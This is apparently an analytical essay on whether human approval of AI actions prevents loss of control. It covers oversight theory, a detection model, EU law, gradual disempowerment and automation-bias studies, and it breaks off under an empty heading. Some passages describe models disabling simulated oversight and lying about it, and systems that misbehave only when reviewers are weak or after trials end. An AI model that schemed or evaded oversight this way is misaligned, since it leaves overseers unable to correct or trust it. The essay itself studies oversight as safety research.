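# Whether keeping humans in the loop lowers the risk of losing control of advanced AI

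## The claim that a human in the loop keeps advanced AI under control

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make a decision before an AI system's output takes effect. Programmers now work this way every day. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that will not build. The assistant reads the error messages, traces the fault to some outdated files, shows a command that would delete the folder holding them, and waits for approval. The programmer glances at the command and clicks "approve", and the assistant deletes the folder.

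Companies and lawmakers assume, and some economists imply, that advanced AI stays under human control as long as it assists people and a person approves what it does. But when a programmer clicks to approve an AI's action on a folder, the click alone is little evidence of control. It also matters whether the programmer knows what else the folder holds, and whether this is the third prompt of the day or the three-hundredth.

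Many coding tools let the programmer turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. The programmer is then on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the assistant only suggested a command for the programmer to type, that would be assistive deployment, the use of AI to advise or draft for a person who decides and acts. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person directing each step. The assistant in the example is an agent that needs approval before it acts. People have long disputed how far requiring approval keeps a tool from being an agent.

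### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The deleted folder falls far short of this, even if it held a week's work, because the programmer still runs the machine and can uninstall the assistant. Most of the harm that human checks catch or miss is similarly recoverable, so evidence about it should be applied to loss of control only with some care.

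Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others do not, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. When people do this monitoring, the second reason is the human-in-the-loop claim, so the wider dispute partly depends on whether people actually notice and stop bad actions.

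According to Bengio and colleagues, losing control of advanced AI would require three things: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Having a person approve commands affects only the deployment, where the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An approval prompt lets a person grant permission one action at a time, so it can help only with actions that pass through it.

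Loss of control could come suddenly or gradually. In the sudden kind, which Bengio and colleagues call active, a system acts against its overseers, for instance by concealing what it does or disabling the tools that monitor it. Researchers have produced crude versions of this in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine such abilities well enough to cause an actual loss of control, partly because agents failed on longer tasks. The point about longer tasks is already out of date, since agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

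In a gradual loss of control, people keep their formal authority but stop directing what happens, because they have come to rely on AI for important decisions. No system overpowers them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences under ordinary incentives, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". To prevent a sudden loss of control, a human reviewer has to catch a rare act that the system may be hiding. A gradual loss may involve no single act to catch, and every approval can be in order. Human review could even hide the problem if people keep signing off on decisions after they have stopped using their own judgement.

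### The dispute over "control"

That summary of Kulveit's argument comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes writers on the subject for rarely defining control before they warn about losing it. Most of the definitions it collects concern control of the AI system. Somani and colleagues (2025), for example, define loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Lee (2021) objects that people never had such control and so cannot lose it. Nyholm (2022) doubts that more control is always better, because self-control is usually good while control over others can amount to slavery. Vacek (2023) replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

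Chin and colleagues ask what people want to keep doing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The paper's term for this capacity is "requisite variety", which comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

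The two approaches lead to different conclusions about whether the programmer is in control. If control means constraining the AI system, the approval prompt is a clear example of it. Under the wider definition, the programmer could approve or reject every command and still be losing control, for example because the assistant now effectively chooses what to build. One person with one button also probably lacks the requisite variety to control thousands of actions a day, however good the button is. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a person and a level, so the programmer may be in control of the build while the employer doesn't know what its software does.

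This definition is broad enough to include many ordinary failures. The paper notes that, under its definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and does not require anything like superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases where recovery is extremely costly or impossible, which limits the subject to failures too serious to learn from by trial and error. The broader definition is still the better guide to gradual loss of control, where constraining the AI system is hardly the problem.

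### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim that a human check keeps AI under control needs four premises:

1. The person sees what matters.
2. The person can judge it.
3. The person has the time and the authority to stop it.
4. The arrangement lasts.

If the first three premises hold, oversight is effective, meaning that the person can notice a harmful act, understand it and stop it in time. The fourth is that this will remain true in the future. Any of the four could fail on its own, and the conclusion would then no longer follow. Even if all four hold, a human check can remove only part of the risk, and how large a part is a theoretical question.

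The first premise is stronger than it looks. The prompt shows the programmer a command, but not what the folder contains or why the assistant chose to delete it. Experiments on people who supervise AI agents test whether they notice harmful steps among harmless ones, and reports of real incidents show what reviewers were and weren't shown.

The reviewer must also be able to judge whether an action is safe. A programmer may read every character of the command and not realize that it is dangerous. Two kinds of evidence are relevant to this premise: tests of whether people can judge work beyond their own ability, and experiments on people who check AI recommendations. The experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. For loss of control, this is probably the most doubtful premise, since the systems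 that people worry about would surpass their reviewers in at least some of the relevant skills.

The best evidence of whether people have enough time and authority to intervene is what they do with the power they have. Usage records, including approval rates for coding agents, can suggest whether reviewers examine proposals or approve them without examining them. Incident reports add cases in which someone saw the problem but could not act quickly enough.

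The last premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it is true when a company first installs the check. Reviewers may not stay competent, which is why studies of deskilling matter here (deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work). Companies may also not keep the check, and evidence on how little it takes to turn an assistant into an agent is relevant to that. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure to cut back safeguards, including limits on permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. A prompt that interrupts a programmer all day is an obvious candidate for such cuts.

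### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person in the loop is effective at oversight if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while admissions staff using a system that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice. A stop button that halts a whole production line is a real option, though an unattractive one, whereas a button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".

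Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risks are near, which interventions are available and what each would do. Self-control means that the person can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion undermines self-control, and so can the job itself. If monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even if the stop button works and the display is clear.

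To meet the condition of fitting intentions, the overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admission system and overrides its high rankings of people of colour. This person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but still makes the outcome worse.

Epistemic access corresponds to the first two premises of the argument above, and causal power and self-control correspond to the third. The argument has no premise about fitting intentions, but it depends on the reviewer wanting to find the harm. This is doubtful for the programmer, who wants the program to build. The paper calls this a role conflict, which can arise when the person who oversees a system also uses it to get a job done. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the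 four conditions, adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but may encourage good ones by making oversight motivating.

The paper is also relevant to whether oversight lasts, though durability is not one of its conditions. Automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for the reviewer to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness, and the reviewer gradually loses the attention that a rare failure would require.

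Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" without the means to understand the command can neither oversee it effectively nor fairly be blamed for it. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough for a given setting. That is reasonable in a general account, but it is the main question for loss of control. A reviewer who stops nine bad deletions in ten is useful in a software firm, but much less reassuring if the tenth act cannot be undone.

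### Who relies on the claim, and why

The general case for keeping a person involved is respectable. People may be better than AI systems at applying social norms and judging unusual cases, and human operators have caught errors that automated systems made. Sterz and colleagues also point to a method in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The machine proceeds if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, people choose more accurately from this set than from all the possible answers. The method directs human attention to cases where the machine is unsure, which suits honest error, but it would not help against a system that was confident and wrong, or one that misreported its confidence.

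Economists who favour AI that complements workers also support assistive deployment, but their concern is wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that automation turns out better for workers when it comes with new labour-intensive tasks, and they list prioritising AI that creates such tasks among the proposed remedies. Most experiments in actual workplaces also find productivity gains of between 15% and 30%. This economic case bears on loss of control only if people who keep doing part of the work also keep control of the whole, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. The fourth premise is also a problem for the economic case, because it is often hard to predict whether a given system will complement workers or displace them, and the pressure to automate could intensify as AI becomes cheaper to run.

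The European Union has put a version of the claim into law. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work. That is the best reason for the rule: oversight is there to catch what testing and design have missed. The people in charge must be in a position to

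- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- interrupt the system through a stop button or something similar.

The list covers much the same ground as the first three premises, but in most cases it does not require a human in the loop. A person on the loop with a stop button can satisfy it. The article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it only for certain biometric identification systems, and even then it allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A person can also be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

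Article 14 also does not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of June that the Council of the EU had approved changes to the Act that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are to follow. By October they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Oversight is hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining when oversight is "effective", or when overseers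 understand a system's limits well enough, remains a challenge. Green's broader criticism is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems.

Microsoft extends the claim to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft intended to ensure that people keep meaningful control over such systems. Microsoft released the draft for public consultation on 14 September 2026 and plans to use a revised version to guide the development of its models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

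These rules apply to the model, whereas Article 14 is mostly about equipping the person. The reasoning is presumably that a reviewer's authority to stop a system is worth little if the system can bypass the reviewer, so the model itself has to be built to yield. If training achieves this, the human check becomes much stronger, because the reviewer is looking for mistakes rather than concealment. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and a model that is still misaligned after training may disregard the code. The reviewer would then have to catch a harmful act without the model's cooperation, as in a sudden loss of control.

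## What theory says a human check can remove

### A simple model

A programmer who approves an assistant's commands will stop some harmful ones and miss others. Suppose the assistant takes N actions, and each has the same small chance p of being harmful. The detection rate, d, is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the programmer stops. On average, the assistant attempts N·p harmful actions, and N·p·(1−d) of them get through.

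For a harm as serious as loss of control, the chance that at least one harmful action gets past the programmer matters more than the average number that do. Each action has a probability p(1−d) of being harmful and getting past the programmer. If the N actions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1−(1−p(1−d))^N.

If N is one million and p is one in a million, the assistant attempts one harmful act on average. These round numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows p for a real system.

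| Detection rate | Harmful acts that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no check) | 1 | 63% | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 times |

A reviewer who catches half of the harmful acts halves the average number that get through, but the chance that at least one gets through falls only from 63% to 39%, because a run may contain several and missing one is enough. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but cuts the average number of misses tenfold, as much as going from no check to 90% does.

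### When the check increases use

So far, exposure (the number of AI actions that could do harm) has been fixed. But it depends on how widely and freely people use the system, and a check may affect that. If the check leads people to use the system k times as much, the average number of harmful acts that get through is k·N·p·(1−d). This is lower than with no check only if k(1−d) is below 1. At a detection rate of 0.5, doubling use cancels the gain, and tripling it raises the chance of at least one harmful act getting through to 78%, which is worse than with no check.

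Only the extra use that the check causes counts towards k. If a company would have given the assistant to just as many programmers without approval prompts, k is 1, however fast use grows. k could be below 1, since prompts slow the work down. But a company may give the assistant access to its live systems only because a programmer approves each command. Exposure then rises even if the number of commands stays the same, because more of them could do serious damage.

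Some evidence suggests that a human veto increases the use of algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) paid people according to how well they forecast and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. This held in all three studies even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes people could make, so people needed only a little control, or perhaps only the feeling of it.

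Relying on the algorithm more improved the participants' forecasts. With a dangerous system, the same effect would be harmful, because a veto too weak to catch much could still lead people to use the system a lot more. The studies establish only the direction of the effect. None of the participants was supervising an agent, and the studies don't provide a value of k for a company deciding how much access to grant.

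### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, d is a fixed property of the reviewer, but attention falls as the workload grows. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take more than eight hours without a break. The million actions in the example would take one person over four years of full-time work.

Suppose a reviewer can examine 1,000 actions a day, catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, and approves any further actions without examining them. If the volume rises to 10,000 actions a day, the reviewer works just as hard but catches only 9% of the harmful ones. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include this among the failures they expect from groups of interacting agents, writing that oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

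One remedy is to show the reviewer only the riskiest actions. If a filter picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, including 80% of the harmful ones, the detection rate recovers to 72%. But much of the oversight then depends on the filter, and the reviewer never sees the harmful actions it misses.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same harmful acts. If two people each catch 90% of harmful acts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 99%. But if 8% of harmful acts look harmless to everybody, two such reviewers together catch only about 92%, and a hundred would do no better. Programmers who trained on the same material and see the same prompt probably share blind spots.

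Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards to a nuclear site may make it less secure for three reasons. A single fault may defeat several safeguards at once (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to one another, and people may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive. Extra risk-taking did not do so by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. A simulation like this can show that adding guards can backfire, but not how often it does.

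In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect each other's performance. Bunn thought the same issue arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Approving the actions of a powerful AI system is surely such a task.

The model also gives all harmful acts equal weight, but an irreversible harm need happen only once, and the chance that it does grows with the number of actions. At a detection rate of 0.9, the chance of at least one miss is about 10% over a million actions but 63% over ten million. If neither p nor d improves, the check delays the harm rather than preventing it. The delay may still be very valuable if people use it to make the system safer.

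The check removes much more risk if the company withdraws the system the first time a reviewer catches a harmful act. Harm then occurs only if the first harmful act gets past the reviewer, which has a probability of at most 1−d. With a detection rate of 0.9, that is at most 10%, whether the system would have taken ten million actions or ten billion. This is probably the best theoretical case for human review as a defence against loss of control. But it requires the company to treat one caught act as evidence about the whole system, so a programmer who clicks "reject" and tells the assistant to try again gets none of this benefit.

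Finally, the model assumes that harmful acts turn up at random. Reviewers might catch 99% of them in nine-tenths of cases but only 20% in the remaining tenth, perhaps because those cases come late in the day. Their average detection rate would be about 91%, which is the right figure for honest mistakes. But a system that could tell the cases apart, and misbehaved only in the weak tenth, would be caught 20% of the time. For such a system, the relevant figure is the lowest detection rate in any situation it can recognise. Experiments on people who supervise AI agents mostly measure averages, which can greatly overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate misbehaviour.

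For a system of this kind, p would also vary. The system might behave well throughout a trial and badly afterwards. Or it might never misbehave because it expects to be caught, in which case the check prevents harm without catching anything. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in a year cannot tell which of these is true, or whether the system would have been safe without the check.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

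Exposure depends on rules as well as users' confidence, because a rule may allow an organisation to use a system only if a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

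Green thinks none of these approaches works. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps them, and most of the controversial systems already had a person making the final decision. People with discretion can overrule the algorithm, but most of the studies Green cites found that they tended to overrule it in the wrong cases. No document defines "meaningful" oversight. Several suggest that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

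Green also argues that the rules do harm because they give a false sense of security. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court knew the program made errors. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion has to be good enough to deal with its errors.

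This is an extreme case of the exposure problem. If the court would have banned the program had judges lacked discretion, the rule raised its use from zero. Then k has no finite value, and the program does more harm than it would have under a ban at any detection rate below 100%.

A false sense of security can also raise p if developers and agencies put less effort into fixing a system because they expect someone to catch its mistakes. If the check multiplies use by k and the chance of harm per action by j, it lowers expected harm only when j·k·(1−d) is below 1. At a detection rate of 0.5, a 40% rise in use and a 50% rise in the chance of harm together cancel the gain.

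Green describes how this neglect might happen. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the person in the loop takes the blame, those who chose and built the system have less reason to improve it.

The best reply is that the alternative to a flawed algorithm with a human check may be a person deciding alone, and people such as judges make mistakes too. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make human predictions more accurate. Human checks also sometimes work, as when child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of a screening tool's errors. They may work better if, for example, reviewers have to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green calls how much they could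 improve an open empirical question.

Green does not propose to abandon human oversight either. He considers only human judgement when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction or decision, and he recommends that institutions do more before that point. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. In other words, the agency would have to produce evidence about d before it could increase N.

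The reply answers the claim that human checks are useless well, but it mostly doesn't address the problem of legitimacy, which is the part of Green's argument that applies best to loss of control. A company that could not defend releasing a powerful autonomous agent may well be able to defend releasing one that asks for approval, but whether that is safe depends on what the people approving its actions catch. The evidence about detection applies less well, because a judge cannot check a prediction about the next two years, whereas a programmer can at least open the folder.

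### The cost of verification

Even a company that knows all this may skimp on review because it is expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of AI and growth on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying the result is w·t/S, where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, and S is the reviewer's experience.

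The delay t may be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from building, or years for a venture capital investment. A long delay burdens the reviewer, who remains answerable for the outcome in the meantime, even if the reading takes ten minutes. Experienced reviewers are quicker, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring them makes verification more expensive.

In the model, a company automates a task when the machine is cheaper than a worker, and verifies the result only if verification costs less than a budget. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and the paper calls these the "Runaway Risk Zone". A company may gain from automating them anyway, because it keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm.

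Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as (1−τ)(1−s)L, where L is the amount of AI labour in use, τ is how well the AI is aligned with human intentions, and s is the share of its work that people can afford to verify. The formula has the same form as N·p·(1−d), but d is the share of harmful acts that reviewers catch in the work they see, while s is the share of all the work that gets checked. If a company verifies 90% of the work, and its reviewers catch 90% of the harmful acts in that part, the overall detection rate is only 81%.

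The formula also gives a limit on how much AI labour a company can use without exceeding a fixed ceiling on harm. Raising the verified share from 90% to 99% raises that limit tenfold. If the company uses all of the extra labour, its output grows but its safety does not improve.

Catalini and colleagues think keeping humans in the loop is a fragile arrangement. AI labour grows with investment, but human time does not. Automation takes over the routine work through which junior staff become competent reviewers, and studies of skill loss provide evidence on this problem. The corrections and audit records that experts produce also become training data, which makes their work cheaper to automate. Companies will be tempted to have AI check AI, but if the two systems miss the same errors, a larger share of work will look verified while alignment gets worse.

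In this theory, review also helps keep the system aligned. Alignment settles at T/(T+ηΔ), where T is the time people spend on steering and verification, Δ is the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify, and η is how strongly that gap causes drift. More human effort therefore lowers p as well as raising the share of work that people check. If all human effort stops while the gap remains, alignment decays exponentially. But these results follow from an equation that Catalini and colleagues assume, and they do not estimate η from data, so it is uncertain whether alignment works this way.

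An important reply is that checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than producing it. People can verify a mathematical proof without knowing how the machine found it, and Catalini and colleagues accept that AI is safe to use for such tasks. The strength of this reply depends on how many tasks are like that. Reid and colleagues observe that software errors surface quickly, which is one reason agents do well at programming. Legal work needs a qualified person's assessment, and for long-range plans there is nothing to check the answer against.

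This reply is weaker when applied to loss of control. A bad proof has no effect until somebody relies on it, so a reviewer can take as long as necessary. But an agent's action may take effect at once, and checking the outcome afterwards doesn't help if people can no longer intervene.

The budget could also rise. Catalini and colleagues argue that strict liability or insurance would make companies pay for more verification, while better monitoring tools would shorten the delay t. These measures should help with harms for which someone can later sue. Liability seems less likely to work for a disaster that leaves no functioning court, or one that causes many times more damage than the company could pay for, unless the insurer or the law requires checks beforehand.

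Agrawal and colleagues (2025), whose work Catalini and colleagues discuss, expect human judgement to become more valuable. They treat AI as a tool that people operate. Machines have to rely on judgements specified in advance, while people can adapt, so in this theory better tools make full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that this human advantage shrinks as companies collect data on how experts decide. Agents' rapid progress on longer tasks supports that reply, though it doesn't prove that the advantage will disappear. Even if Agrawal and colleagues are right, more valuable judgement doesn't guarantee effective oversight, because a company might pay someone well to decide what to build without paying anyone to read the commands its agents run.

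### Competition and gradual disempowerment

The arguments so far concern failures that a better reviewer could have stopped. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment that could happen without any such failure. They expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, and organisations that keep people in those roles to fall behind.

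The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As that dependence disappears, much of the pressure to serve people disappears too, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist losing it in the others. A politician may still sign the laws, but AI systems would suggest, draft and implement them.

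The simple model doesn't capture this, since people can lose their influence even when p is zero for every action. Competition also discourages firms from using the check, since a firm that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than a rival that doesn't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the case for gradual disempowerment is unconvincing if AI is well aligned. Some people would lose their wages but still own capital, which aligned AI could invest for them. Governments could tax AI systems' income. The leaders of a few states and companies would have truthful advisers to warn them of what was coming, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. Handing decisions to aligned AI might even be wise, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

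The essay concludes that the convincing versions of the story involve either misaligned AI or power concentrated in the hands of a few people. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers little reassurance about human checks. If AI advisers to a government are aligned with the state in general, officials may come to approve their advice without scrutiny. If the advisers are aligned with one leader, that leader gains enormous power, even though a human is still in the loop and the check may work perfectly for that leader.

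People may also fail to coordinate even if they notice the problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a formal model of competing firms that all know exactly how automation reduces workers' income and therefore spending. The firms still automate more than would be best for them jointly, because each keeps the savings from its own automation but bears only part of the lost demand. The model is about spending rather than control, and a government could step in where firms fail to agree, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people will solve a problem because they can see it.

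Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. Disruptive technology has often provoked resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the film and television writers whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

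Resistance makes it less likely that people will lose power smoothly, but it may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A country that insists on human approval might show that the requirement is affordable, or it might lose business to a country that doesn't require it. Much therefore depends on whether governments can enforce human checks on competitors as well as on the firms that would have kept them anyway.

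## Experiments on people checking AI recommendations

Even if a government forced every company to keep a human check, safety would still depend on how many harmful acts the checkers catch. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured something close to this by giving people a machine's recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how often people notice the errors. They usually find automation bias, which means that many people trust the machine over better evidence they can see.

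### A simulated flight

The best-known experiment appears in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that seems to describe the same study, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

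An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

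On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So people can overestimate how fallible a machine is and still fail to check it. This is a bad sign for rules such as the AI Act's Article 14, which depend on overseers remaining aware of automation bias.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. (The published abstract states that unaided participants did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong.) Aided students responded correctly to about eleven more events where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. That helps in ordinary work but does harm if a single missed event can outweigh all the others, because the aid made people worse at catching its errors, which was their job.

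### Attention, time and rarity

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and traced these errors to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as the joystick did in the flight simulator. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The programmer who approves an assistant's commands while thinking about the next feature is dividing their attention much as the students did.

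More time can also make people more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that they improve on the machine's advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. In one experiment, those who got a machine's advice saw it before they looked at the image, and the shorter time reduced accuracy with or without advice. In another, they saw the advice after they had looked, and the shorter time reduced accuracy only for people working without it. At either speed, people and machine together mostly did worse than the machine would have done alone.

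Harmful acts by a working AI system are presumably rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned to give up quickly because the target was nearly always absent.

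Breast cancer screening has the same problem outside the laboratory. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. If a harmful command turned up once in a million, a reviewer who read 500 a week would wait about 38 years, on average, to see one. Experiments of this kind cannot test such rarity directly. But a company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real ones, which would make targets less rare and let the company estimate how often reviewers catch them.

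### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Students in a simulator may not care much about the result, and they have no expertise to rely on. Experiments on doctors address the lack of expertise and partly address the possible lack of motivation.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that rate fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

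An AI system that misses a cancer can also mislead radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least some of them never properly examined the evidence, rather than weighing it and siding with the AI. If so, a better explanation of the evidence would not have helped them much.

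Studies from the early 2000s found similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study of heart tracings, in which correct advice made physicians more accurate but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without advice.

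Training people to use AI has not solved the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did so. The physicians whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose version had none. The trial could not show whether the course had helped, because every physician had taken it.

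In two experiments covered by Digital Health Insights, an AI system sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment, although they all responded alike. Doctors gave the treatment and saw who recovered, which should have been enough to expose the mistake. They did not notice it, even in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors did about as well as lay people had in an earlier study.

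### When the machine gets worse

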